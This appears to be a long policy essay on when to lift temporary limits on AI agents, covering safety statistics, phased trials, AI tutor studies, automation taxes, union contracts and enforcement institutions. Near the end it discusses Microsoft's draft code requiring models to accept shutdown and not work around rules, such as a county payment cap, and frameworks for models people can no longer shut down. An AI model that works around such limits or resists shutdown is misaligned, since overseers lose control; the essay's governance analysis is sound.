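In Utah's pilot, physicians check 250 prescriptions in each medication group in advance. If they found nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%, by the rule of three. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases would be missed in 78% of such trials, since 0.999²⁵⁰ is 0.78. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the physicians would need to check about 3,000 prescriptions.

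A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 1.9% for 250 cases. The bound also holds only if reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch only 60%, finding no failures in 250 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%. Repeat renewals by the same patients weaken the evidence further.

The county has a harder job because it wants to show that the agent is at least as good as its caseworkers. Suppose the caseworkers wrongly refuse 2% of eligible claimants. If the agent's true rate is 1%, the county needs to audit about 1,000 eligible claims to have an 80% chance of showing that the agent is better. If the agent's true rate is 1.5%, the county needs to audit about 4,400.

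An exit criterion should specify how many times the agent may try, as well as the pass mark. Suppose the county lifts the limit after 150 claims without an error. An agent that is no better than the caseworkers has only a 5% chance of passing. If the vendor can retake the test every month, that agent has a 45% chance of passing at least once in a year.

### How many miles make a car safe

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The requirement falls to about 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components,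 and rises to more than 420 million at 99%.

Those figures assume a perfect record. To estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, researchers would need to observe 96 deaths. The same hundred cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove such cars safe by test driving them before release. They called for new testing methods and for regulations designed from the start to change with the technology.

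Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They have been in many crashes, so the similarity to the 275 million figure is a coincidence, but the distance is easily long enough to compare injuries.

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal rules require it to file. For human drivers, it takes crashes from police records and mileage from state data for the same areas, leaving out freeways. It then weights the human figure toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises it to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Without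 the allowance for unreported crashes, the human figure would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the finding that Waymo has a lower rate doesn't depend on that step.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, checked an earlier period by a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the description of every reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million miles, they found 68% fewer such crashes than among human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

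This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than the average driver does. It can't settle several other questions:

- **Deaths.** At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles to judge.
- **Freeways.** Waymo leaves them out for the same reason, so its 82% was no argument against California's freeway ban in November.
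- **Other places and companies.** Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for either. Waymo's current cities get hardly any snow.
- **Other comparisons.** The average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Many passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi, and no public data show how often taxi drivers crash.

About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were also empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because Waymo finds a similar reduction in crashes where an airbag went off, and airbags go off in empty cars too.

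Simulation can add some evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a reconstruction can include only crashes that people have had, so it could not have been used to predict that a car would pull over with a pedestrian underneath, as Cruise's did.

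A regulator also shouldn't demand near-perfection before lifting a limit if people are dying in the meantime. Waymo cites another RAND modeling study, in which releasing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

### Harms that need a comparison group

If applications from casual workers fall by 12% over two years, the agent may have discouraged these workers from applying, or local employers may have offered more regular hours. To tell these explanations apart, the county needs to know how applications changed where there was no agent.

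Suppose the county has twelve offices. It draws lots to set their order, gives the agent to the first three now, and adds three more every six months. The offices still waiting are the comparison group. If casual workers' applications fall by 12% in the offices with the agent and 5% in those without, the agent's effect is a fall of about seven percentage points. Drawing lots matters because managers would otherwise tend to start with the best-run offices. It is also a fair way to share out something the county can't introduce everywhere at once.

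Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, used this method on a large scale. They grouped classes by subject and level, then randomly chose which would start using AI at once and which would wait one term. Instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. Students sat exams without AI, and the researchers compared how much scores had changed since earlier years in the AI classes and the waiting classes. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the AI classes, enough to move a median student to about the 60th percentile.

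The trial covered 7,200 students, but its analysis of learning included only 44 classes, counting each class once per term. The plausible effect therefore ranged from almost nothing (0.02) to very large (0.51). The county would have the same difficulty because its tens of thousands of claims would come from only twelve offices, and one bad manager could distort the result.

Phased introduction also allows comparison for only a limited time. Once the last three offices get the agent after 18 months, no comparison group is left, so the county would miss a harm that takes three years to develop. It could make those offices wait longer, but their claimants would get slower decisions in the meantime.

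Rumours are harder to deal with. If people in one town hear that applying is hopeless and tell their cousins in the next, applications fall at both offices and the comparison understates the harm. Choosing towns that are far apart would help. But some effects reach the whole country, such as a change in how people feel about asking the state for help. For those, researchers can only make comparisons with other countries or with the past, which are much weaker.

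### AI tutors in three settings

Even a good trial shows only what happened in one place. Three recent randomized trials of AI tutors had very different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone, and Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) reports on remedial mathematics in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers undergraduates at a large public university in the United States.

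| Setting | How students used the tutor | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | In pairs, in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, with teachers leading | +0.26 in mathematics |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | One click away during daily practice on Khan Academy, over two school years | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in mathematics |
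| US university, 2,379 students | As an optional help within their courses | −0.37 in final grades, comparing sections of the same course |

The Sierra Leone result may not hold in university classrooms, and the university result may not hold in Sierra Leone. Either one read alone could mislead, since the first gives good reason to let AI tutors into every school and the second to keep them out.

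The details suggest why the results differ. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned each lesson around the tutor and led a discussion afterwards. In Tennessee, students had to ask the tutor for help, and the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days. The gains there resembled those from Khan Academy without AI. At the university, students with the tutor took part much less in their courses' online activities, which may be why they lost ground.

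Li and colleagues found gains at universities too, and credit them to letting instructors design the tools. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because their trial compared instructors' AI tools with no such tools, not with a standard tutor chosen by the university. The four trials also differ in age group, subject, software and length, so nobody can yet say which difference matters most.

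Averages can hide differences within one setting as well. In Sierra Leone, the students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. At the university, the estimated losses were greater for students who were the first in their family to go to college. The agent could meet an exit criterion based on the average while harming the people the limit was supposed to protect. The county should check casual workers' results separately, and it will need more claims to do so.

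Knowing why a harm occurs is therefore more useful when an agent moves to a new setting. If the county finds that its agent's errors come from payslips with irregular hours, a neighboring county with many seasonal farm workers can expect more errors. The neighbor would learn very little from knowing only that the agent wrongly refuses 1% of claimants.

### When the developer changes the model

In a discussion among safety engineers about Kalra and Paddock's argument, software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that inferring future safety from past miles assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). AI products rarely stay the same long enough for this inference to hold.

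Google replaced the model behind its tutor two-thirds of the way through the Sierra Leone trial. In Tennessee, Khan Academy changed the tutor during the second year so that it opened by default. The measured effects therefore come from a mix of versions. Google and Fab AI defend this by arguing that ordinary classrooms also get whatever version is current. That is reasonable for a school deciding whether AI tutors are worth trying, but less so for a regulator deciding whether a particular version is safe.

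A strict rule would restart the count after every update. The county could accept this for common errors, since its agent handles 4,000 claims a month. But the rule would not work for rare harms, because no version would last long enough to be tested for them, and developers might delay safety fixes to avoid restarting the count.

Waymo does the opposite in its published comparison and pools every version. It argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics, and it tests each new version separately before release. But pooling can hide a bad update. Suppose a new version had twice the injury crash rate and drove ten million miles. The pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, which would be easy to miss. Counted separately, the new version would have about 13 injury crashes where the old rate predicts seven, which should at least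 prompt an investigation.

A compromise would be to test how much each update changes the agent's decisions. The county could keep 2,000 old claims with known right answers and run each new version on them. If 15 decisions change, a caseworker can check them all in an afternoon, but if 300 change, the agent should go back to an earlier stage. This works well for decisions about a fixed file but badly for a tutor, because students' next messages depend on what the tutor wrote, and nobody can tell from old conversations how they would have answered the new version.

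### Who has to prove it, and by when

Suppose the county allows an error rate of at most 1%, and auditors find two errors in 250 claims. The rate in the sample is 0.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.9%. The sample is too small to show whether the agent meets the standard, so the limit stays if the vendor has the burden of proof and is lifted if critics have it.

Early in a technology's life, most evidence is inconclusive, so the decision to lift a limit often depends on who bears the burden of proof. There is a good case for putting it on the developer when the harm would be irreversible. The developer also holds the logs and can usually gather evidence more easily than anyone else. The case is weaker when the agent would replace something harmful, because the people hurt by delay have no say in how fast the developer collects its data.

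In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that policymakers should use modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail) as well as observed harms, rather than wait for harm to occur. In fairness, a developer should be able to use the same kinds of evidence to get a limit lifted, so a regulator who accepts a simulation as a reason to impose a limit should not reject all simulations that favour the product.

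Lawmakers can shift the burden of proof over time by choosing how a limit ends. A sunset clause ends the limit on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so its supporters have to make their case again. A review clause keeps the limit in place until a review changes it, so the burden stays with its critics. Bommasani and colleagues favour ways to revise thresholds, and to replace the measure itself if it stops being useful.

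Neither clause guarantees that anyone looks at the evidence. The US Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made most of them permanent and repeatedly extended others. Its ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004, after ten years, while researchers were still arguing about its effects. If a sunset clause ends the county's limit after 18 months whatever happens, a vendor with bad results also has a reason to withhold them until then.

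Combining the two would give both sides a reason to gather evidence. The limit could expire after 18 months if the vendor has handed over complete data and the county hasn't shown that the agent breaches the standard. It would stay if the vendor withheld data, and lapse if the vendor cooperated but the county never did its audit. This might work for a harm that shows up within 18 months, but a slower one would need a later expiry date.

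### Recombinant DNA and the red flag

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, in which researchers join genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a bacterium carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments they estimated to be more dangerous.

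The US National Institutes of Health turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms, or strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines prohibited the most dangerous experiments.

Scientists then tested the fears directly. They found that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium E. coli colonised the human gut poorly. Researchers also put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found them far less infectious than the virus. The institutes began relaxing the guidelines in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

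Evidence was probably not the only reason the limit was eased. The biologists who wanted more freedom had helped to write the rules and judge the results, and a new biotechnology industry was eager to start. But the limit also helped people learn, because it allowed the safer experiments from the start, including ones that tested the danger. The institutes could also change it without a new law, because it was a condition of the funding they gave.

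Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 was much harder to adjust. It applied to heavy steam engines on ordinary roads, where they frightened horses and damaged the surface. It set a speed limit of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards in front with a red flag. In 1878 Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag but still required someone to walk at least 20 yards ahead.

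British law treated light petrol cars as locomotives until 1896, when Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons. It is partly unfair to blame the red-flag rules for holding back British carmaking, as critics have done ever since, because practical petrol cars had existed for only about ten years and the original rule had a sensible purpose. The better criticism is that Parliament limited a whole class of machine instead of the weight and noise that caused the trouble. The limit also stopped anyone in Britain from showing that a lighter vehicle could go faster safely, so the evidence had to come from abroad. In 1895 Émile Levassor drove from Paris to Bordeaux and back, more than 700 miles, at an average of about 15 miles an hour.

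## Slowing automation so that workers can adjust

A county that fully understood its agent could still have a reason to delay it. Suppose the agent decides every claim correctly, so the county no longer needs its 40 caseworkers. The county can predict without a trial that they will lose their jobs, but a delay would still give them time to retrain, find other work or reach retirement.

Most other arguments for delay get weaker as an agent proves reliable, but the argument for giving workers time to adjust gets stronger, because a better agent replaces more people. The county therefore can't use an error rate to decide when to lift the limit. It could instead set an end date, or wait until most of the caseworkers have found other jobs.

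Workers have lost jobs to machines for centuries, usually without any imposed delay, and customers have gained from lower prices. Supporters of a delay therefore have to explain why the pace firms choose would be wrong for society as a whole. Economists have offered several explanations.

### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from two difficulties that displaced workers face. They take time to move to another occupation, often with a period of unemployment or retraining, and they can't easily borrow against their future earnings in the meantime.

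Firms decide how much to automate by using the market interest rate to compare costs now with profits later. Suppose that automating a task lowers a worker's income by $10,000 this year but raises it by $13,000 in five years, after she has moved to an occupation where automation has pushed wages up. At an interest rate of 4%, the later gain is worth about $10,700 today, so she would be better off if she could borrow at that rate. But nobody will lend to her while she retrains, and she can't use her future income to pay her rent now, so she would prefer the firm to automate more slowly.

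The firm has no reason to take her preference into account. Beraja and Zorzi proved that firms then automate too much, even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about equality. In their basic model, a tax on automation, combined with measures that influence how workers change jobs, makes displaced workers better off without making anyone worse off.

They then fitted a more detailed model to the US economy, including changes in wages by occupation since 1980. The best tax lengthens the half-life of automation from 16 years to 22. The half-life is roughly the time the economy takes to get halfway through the change. In this version, displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, but other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%.

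The overall gain is 0.20%. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put it at 4%, twenty times as much. The estimate evidently depends heavily on how economists build the model, so the finding that some slowing helps is more reliable than any estimate of how much it helps.

### Workers without insurance

In the model in *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024), workers are all alike until a machine arrives that can do some of their jobs. None of them could buy insurance against having one of those jobs. A government that counted everyone's welfare equally would want to make up for the lack of insurance, and a temporary tax on the machines is a rough way to do so.

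The tax helps because a worker in an automated job can earn only as much as it costs to have a machine do the work:

wage = (1 + τ) ÷ A

Here 1 ÷ A is the cost of the machine that replaces one worker, and τ is the tax rate. If a machine does a year's work for $40,000, the worker earns $40,000. A 10% tax on the machine raises her wage to $44,000.

How long the tax should last depends on how quickly people leave the automated jobs. If they leave at a rate α, the share remaining after t years is e^(−αt). Lehr and Restrepo estimate from US data that α is only 2.7% a year for routine jobs. At that rate, 76% of the workers are still in those jobs after ten years, and half have left after about 26 years.

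If workers could move quickly, a long delay would have little value. Lehr and Restrepo also studied Colombia, which cut its tariffs abruptly in 1990 and exposed workers in protected industries to foreign competition. They estimate that about 3% of those workers moved to other industries each year. About 20% a year would have had to move to justify such a fast reform.

They found no gain from slowing technological progress itself. A small tax on a machine discourages only the uses that barely save money, and the government can return the revenue to households. Slower invention makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue. The argument supports slower adoption of agents, but not slower research into better ones.

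### Older workers who cannot change occupation

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, who later modeled mandatory trials of AI, assume that people choose between routine and non-routine work when they are young and can't switch later. Markets in the model work properly, but a government that wants to help routine workers can see only people's incomes, not their occupations.

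If the government is generous to everyone who earns $30,000, an engineer who could earn far more may cut her hours until she earns $30,000 too. A tax on robots narrows the gap between her hourly wage and a routine worker's, which makes cutting her hours less attractive and lets the government be more generous.

Once the older routine workers have retired, the best robot tax is zero, because young people can still choose other work. But the government would be tempted to break its promise to end the tax, because in every later decade other routine workers would be too old to switch, and taxing robots would help them too. Young people who expected the tax to continue would have less reason to learn non-routine skills.

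The three models give taxes of similar size:

| Model | Problem | Best tax on automation | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | About 5%, rising to 7% over a decade | Roughly zero by year 25 |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers have no insurance against displacement | 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995 | Down to 1% by 2020 in the least gradual scenario |
| Rebelo and colleagues | The government can't see who needs help | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% in successive decades | 30 years |

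These taxes would slow adoption but still allow machines to be used wherever they saved a lot of money. None of the models supports banning the machines. A fourth model, about lasting inequality rather than adjustment, gives an even smaller tax on robots of 1–3.7%, according to Slashdot's *A Modest Robot Levy Could Help Combat Effects of Automation*.

### If agents spread faster than earlier machines

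The estimates for routine jobs come from a change that took decades. If agents spread faster, displaced workers may overwhelm retraining programs. Suppose a local college can retrain ten caseworkers a year. If the county lays off ten a year for four years, each can start retraining immediately, but if it lays off all 40 in the same month, the last ten wait three years, and some of them will give up on working.

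*Too fast to adjust* (2026) models an economy in which displaced workers queue for retraining. The retraining system can take in 2.625% of the workforce a year, which is the share that loses its jobs in the busiest year of a slow transition. The model assumes that 8% of displaced workers leave the labor force for good in the slow transition, and it calculates that faster adoption raises this share to 26%. With faster adoption, those who do find new jobs also start them at around the same time, which temporarily lowers wages where they go.

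The queue is a reason to add places at the college as well as to slow automation. In the model, there is less reason to slow down when places are very scarce, because many workers then leave the labor force even in a slow transition.

All these arguments depend on workers being able to find other jobs. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects AI to displace workers in two phases, first as earlier machines did and later by making large areas of human work obsolete. In the second phase, a 45-year-old caseworker who spent the delay retraining as a bookkeeper might lose the new job too. A delay would still help a colleague two years from retirement, but most people would need an income more than extra time.

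### Dockworkers, writers and actors

Unions have won some of the clearest limits of this kind. The *Master Contract* between USMX, an alliance of shipping and port employers, and the International Longshoremen's Association covers container ports from Maine to Texas. Until September 30, 2030, employers may not develop fully automated terminals, use equipment "devoid of human interaction", or operate ship-to-shore cranes by remote control. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* contrasts this with a terminal in Long Beach, California, where driverless trucks and automatic cranes have replaced human operators.

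The contract delays less drastic technology rather than banning it. An employer must notify the union before buying it, then negotiate staffing locally for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, after which it goes to binding arbitration. The process takes about seven months, plus the hearings. A terminal that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for the port's workers.

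The contract also lets employers install new remotely operated yard cranes, but requires at least one operator per crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. This protects the operators' jobs but reduces the saving that might have justified buying the cranes.

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, kept the AI protections it won after its 2023 strike (WGA, 2026). For example, a studio can't require a writer to use AI. The new contract, which runs until May 1, 2030, also requires companies to notify the union when they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment.

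The actors' contract runs until June 30, 2030, and covers "synthetics". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes these as performers that a studio creates entirely with generative AI and that do not replicate a particular person. Producers state that they do not intend to use one in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026). Particle News' *SAG-AFTRA Ratifies Four-Year Deal Locking In AI Limits and Pension Merger* (2026) reports that the union can take disputes to binding arbitration. If an arbitrator counted savings on wages as "value", the clause would protect very few actors.

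The end dates come from the bargaining calendar, not from an estimate of how long workers need. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA explains in *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) that studios proposed a four-year term, instead of the usual three, to make the industry more stable. The dockworkers' contract lasts six years. If dockworkers changed jobs at the 2.7% a year that Lehr and Restrepo estimate for routine workers, only about 15% of them would have moved by the end, so their union would have good reason to demand the same limits again in 2030.

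### Taxes, compulsory operators and dismissals

Few governments have tried anything like the taxes in the models. Beraja and Zorzi note that South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, that Nevada introduced an excise tax on self-driving vehicles, and that the parliament of Geneva proposed taxing automated checkouts. US taxes favour automation over other investment, so the federal government could slow it somewhat just by removing that advantage.

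The usual justification for rules that require a human operator is safety, even when unions support them partly to save jobs. In 2024, the US Federal Railroad Administration required most trains to have at least two crew members. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human safety operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed both.

Such rules can long outlast their original reason. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949 because of the fire risk, and Oregon did the same in 1951. Oregon lifted its ban only in 2023, long after drivers in nearly every other state had shown they could fill a tank safely. Anyone who wants to protect attendants' jobs temporarily should say so and set an end date, because evidence about fires can't show when the attendants have found other work.

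A government can also leave companies free to automate but restrict dismissals. In December 2025, Beijing's labor authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators found that a technology company had unlawfully dismissed a worker who collected map data by hand. The company had moved the work to AI and argued that this was a major change in circumstances, which can justify dismissal under Chinese law. The arbitrators disagreed because the company had chosen to make the change. New York State doesn't forbid layoffs caused by automation, but since March 2025 it has asked employers that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause.

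### What is happening in call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for displacement, because chatbots can already do much of the work. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, after falling in none of the previous 62, going back to 2009.

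The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. Revelio also compared call-centre employment with other office employment in middle-income countries. The two grew together before ChatGPT, but since its launch call-centre employment has stalled or shrunk while other office employment has kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, though causes specific to call centres, such as customers preferring apps to telephones, could still explain the decline. Revelio builds its headcounts largely from online profiles, which may miss many call-centre workers.

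The company's data on people who leave are more worrying. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, customer success or software and data work, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Most of these workers find other work, but not the better jobs that optimists about retraining expect.

By contrast, call-centre employment grew in 2025 in the Philippines, one of the world's main providers of this work. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports industry figures showing that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers that year, an increase of roughly 3.7%, and employed 1.68 million.

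Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine figure covers more than call centres and stops at the end of 2025. Companies may also be moving work from richer countries to the Philippines even as the worldwide total falls. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI makes it easier to trade labor across borders by reducing the language barrier. Punongbayan also points out that growth doesn't show that AI has had no effect, since the industry might have hired more people without it.

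Broader evidence from 2026 shows little mass displacement so far. Punongbayan cites a June assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment. A Stanford study of payroll data found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had lagged in occupations exposed to AI, compared with workers of the same age in other jobs, mostly because employers were hiring fewer of them. The researchers call this an early indicator, not proof that AI was the cause.

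Call-centre employment worldwide is falling by an average of about 2% a year. An industry can shrink at that rate by not replacing people who quit, so many of the people harmed may be applicants who are not hired. The current pace is only a weak reason to slow automation. A forecast that displacement is about to speed up would be a stronger one, and the latest quarter in Revelio's data did have the steepest fall yet.

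### Who should pay for the adjustment

The most obvious objection to slowing automation is that it leaves everyone else with higher prices and lower productivity. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo reply that the least profitable automation displaces workers but adds little to productivity, so society loses little from a small tax that stops mainly that kind. This argument doesn't support a ban on fully automated terminals, which also blocks the machines that would save the most.

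Critics also object that limits protect people who have jobs but harm those who don't. The call-centre evidence supports them, because a rule against dismissals does nothing for a 22-year-old whom nobody hires. Rebelo and colleagues would answer that she can still choose another occupation, while a 58-year-old can't. That is a fair reason to favour older workers for a limited time, but a poor one for renewing the protection for each new group. Governments could do more for young people by paying for the apprenticeships that Punongbayan recommends.

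The strongest alternative is to let automation go ahead while supporting the workers it displaces. Beraja and Zorzi agree that the government would not need to tax automation if it could fully relieve displaced workers' financial problems. Lehr and Restrepo also accept that wage subsidies aimed at exactly the right workers would be better than a tax.

Governments find it hard to aim support that precisely. When a travel agent loses her job, officials can't easily tell whether AI, a recession or a bad manager was responsible. Support is also expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average displaced worker to help as much as their tax does. The total would be orders of magnitude more than the United States budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for workers displaced by foreign competition. That programme stopped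 taking new applicants in 2022.

A single employer doesn't have the same difficulty. The county knows which 40 people its agent would replace, and $20,000 for each of them comes to $800,000. It could switch the agent on at once, so that families no longer wait for a decision, and keep paying the caseworkers while they retrain. Concern for its staff is therefore a good reason to delay the layoffs rather than the agent.

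Some proposals combine support for workers with a tax on machines. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer) models workers who vote on how to manage automation. The best policy for them is to tax capital more heavily than labor and spend the money on a partial basic income. Taxing capital also makes machines more expensive, so it would probably slow automation somewhat.

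American ports have had a charge of this kind since 1960, when shipping containers were beginning to replace the gangs who loaded cargo by hand. Arbitrators ordered shipping companies to pay up to a dollar a ton on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The charge didn't stop containers from taking over world trade. The arbitrators imposed it only for the length of the contract then in force, but employers still pay it, and under the current contract the money supplements dockworkers' wages. Employers also pay a dollar for health care, which dates from 1971, and another for wages, from 1977. Inflation has removed about 90% of the original dollar's value, so the charge has shrunk much as the economists' taxes would, though nobody planned this.

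## Who sets the limits and who enforces them

Arbitrators could make shipping companies pay a dollar a ton because the companies had agreed to arbitration in their contract. AI companies have made few such agreements, so most limits on automated agents require someone with the power to impose them. For the county's agent, that could be the state legislature, a regulator, a court, the vendor's insurer or the vendor itself.

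### Five institutions compared

| Institution | What it can know | Speed | Independence from the company | Power to stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | General patterns, mostly from hearings and experts | Months or years | Elected, but open to lobbying | Can ban a type of use, but rarely deals with one product |
| Regulator that grants permits or waivers | One product in detail, often from the company's own reports | Days or weeks | Varies | Can suspend the permit |
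| Court | One case in great detail, usually after the harm | Usually years, though emergency orders take days | High | Can order a halt or award damages |
| Insurer | Past claims, and whatever it asks before selling a policy | Usually once a year, at renewal | The company pays it, but it loses money on harm | Only if the company must have insurance |
| The company | The most, including tests of unreleased models | Immediate | None | Complete, unless people have downloaded copies |

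A regulator has much more power when companies need its permit to operate. California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's driverless cars, which was slow for a safety decision but far quicker than passing a law. The European Union bans certain uses without requiring permits, so officials first have to discover a violation. But permits are useful only if the right people control them. Utah's medical board wanted the prescription pilot suspended but had no power to suspend it.

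Courts are the most independent, and they don't need a new law for every technology. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, describes several tools they already have. Someone who sues over an injury normally has to prove carelessness, which is hard when nobody can explain why the software failed. Courts can sometimes presume carelessness from the type of accident, or hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. In 2013 a federal court let lawsuits over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed, although the plaintiff's expert could not identify a precise software bug with certainty.

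Dickinson also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI would count as reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average for everyone doing the same task, human or AI. The standard would therefore tighten automatically as the technology improved. Suppose caseworkers decide 75% of a state's claims and wrongly refuse 2% of theirs, while AI agents decide the rest and wrongly refuse 1.2% of theirs. If the weights are shares of the work, the standard is 1.8%. Once agents decide 90% of claims, it falls to about 1.3%, so an agent that used to pass could fail without getting any worse.

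Lawsuits come after the harm, and a family that loses $400 will rarely sue. This is another reason to combine liability with a required trial run, as Guerreiro and colleagues suggested in 2023.

An insurer could require an audit before it covers the county's vendor, much as fire insurers have long asked for sprinklers. This works best when losses are independent. Suppose 500 counties use agents, each with a 1% chance a year of a fault that costs $2 million. If the faults are unrelated, the insurer expects five claims a year and will almost never pay more than 15 claims. If all the counties use the same model and share the fault, the average cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion at once. It might sensibly refuse to sell the policy, which would stop a small vendor in a state that required insurance. A large vendor could insure itself, as Utah allows.

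### Limits that companies set for themselves

Companies know the most about their own models, and some have started to propose limits. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the county's $900 cap blocked a payment, an agent that followed the code would leave the claim unpaid instead of looking for another way to pay it.

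Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. Even then, the code would only describe how a model should behave. It would not enforce a limit the way a cap built into the payment system does. Microsoft also looks for dangerous abilities under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which covers models that can complete expert-level tasks autonomously and models that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes rebuilding the company's internal standard so that requirements can adapt more readily to new risks. That flexibility is useful, but it also makes it easier for Microsoft to weaken the requirements, which it can do without outside approval.

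OpenAI wants companies to adopt shared limits. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits, which would change over time, on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

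The education technology writer Stephen Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*, commentary, 2026). That is too harsh if he objects to the limits changing, since temporary limits are supposed to loosen. But the proposal has no enforcer, so a company could call whatever safeguards it already has "adequate", and on that point his criticism is fairer.

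The proposed yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each word (strictly, each fragment of text) that actually comes next, its loss over N words is:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

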